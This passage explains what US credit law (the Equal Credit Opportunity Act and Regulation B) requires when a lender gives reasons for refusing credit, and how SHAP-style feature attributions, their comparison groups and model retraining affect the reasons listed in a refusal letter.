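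### American rules on refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the rule's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the system scored, and the lender must not omit a principal one. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary. It doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

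A list of top attributions comes much closer to meeting these requirements. Under the commentary, a lender can choose reasons from a credit score by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed. For a model that adds up a separate score for each feature, marginal SHAP values with the same comparison group give exactly these differences. The lender would report only the features that raised the risk, so the letter would list missed payments and debt but not income.

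Changing the background data can reverse the sign of a feature's score, so the two comparison groups can produce different reasons. Debt, for example, could appear in the refusal letter as a reason with one group but not with the other.

The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. Similarity is harder to establish for a tree ensemble that contains interactions, because the model has no separate score for each factor. The lender should at least confirm that its reasons don't change with the background sample. It should also explain the version of the model that made the decision, since retraining can change the main reason for a refusal.

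Even a letter that meets the American requirements may mislead an applicant who treats the reasons as advice. "Level of debt" could be an accurate reason for the refusal even though repaying £1,000 would raise this applicant's predicted risk. The lender could avoid the misunderstanding by adding the result of the direct query, though Regulation B doesn't require this.
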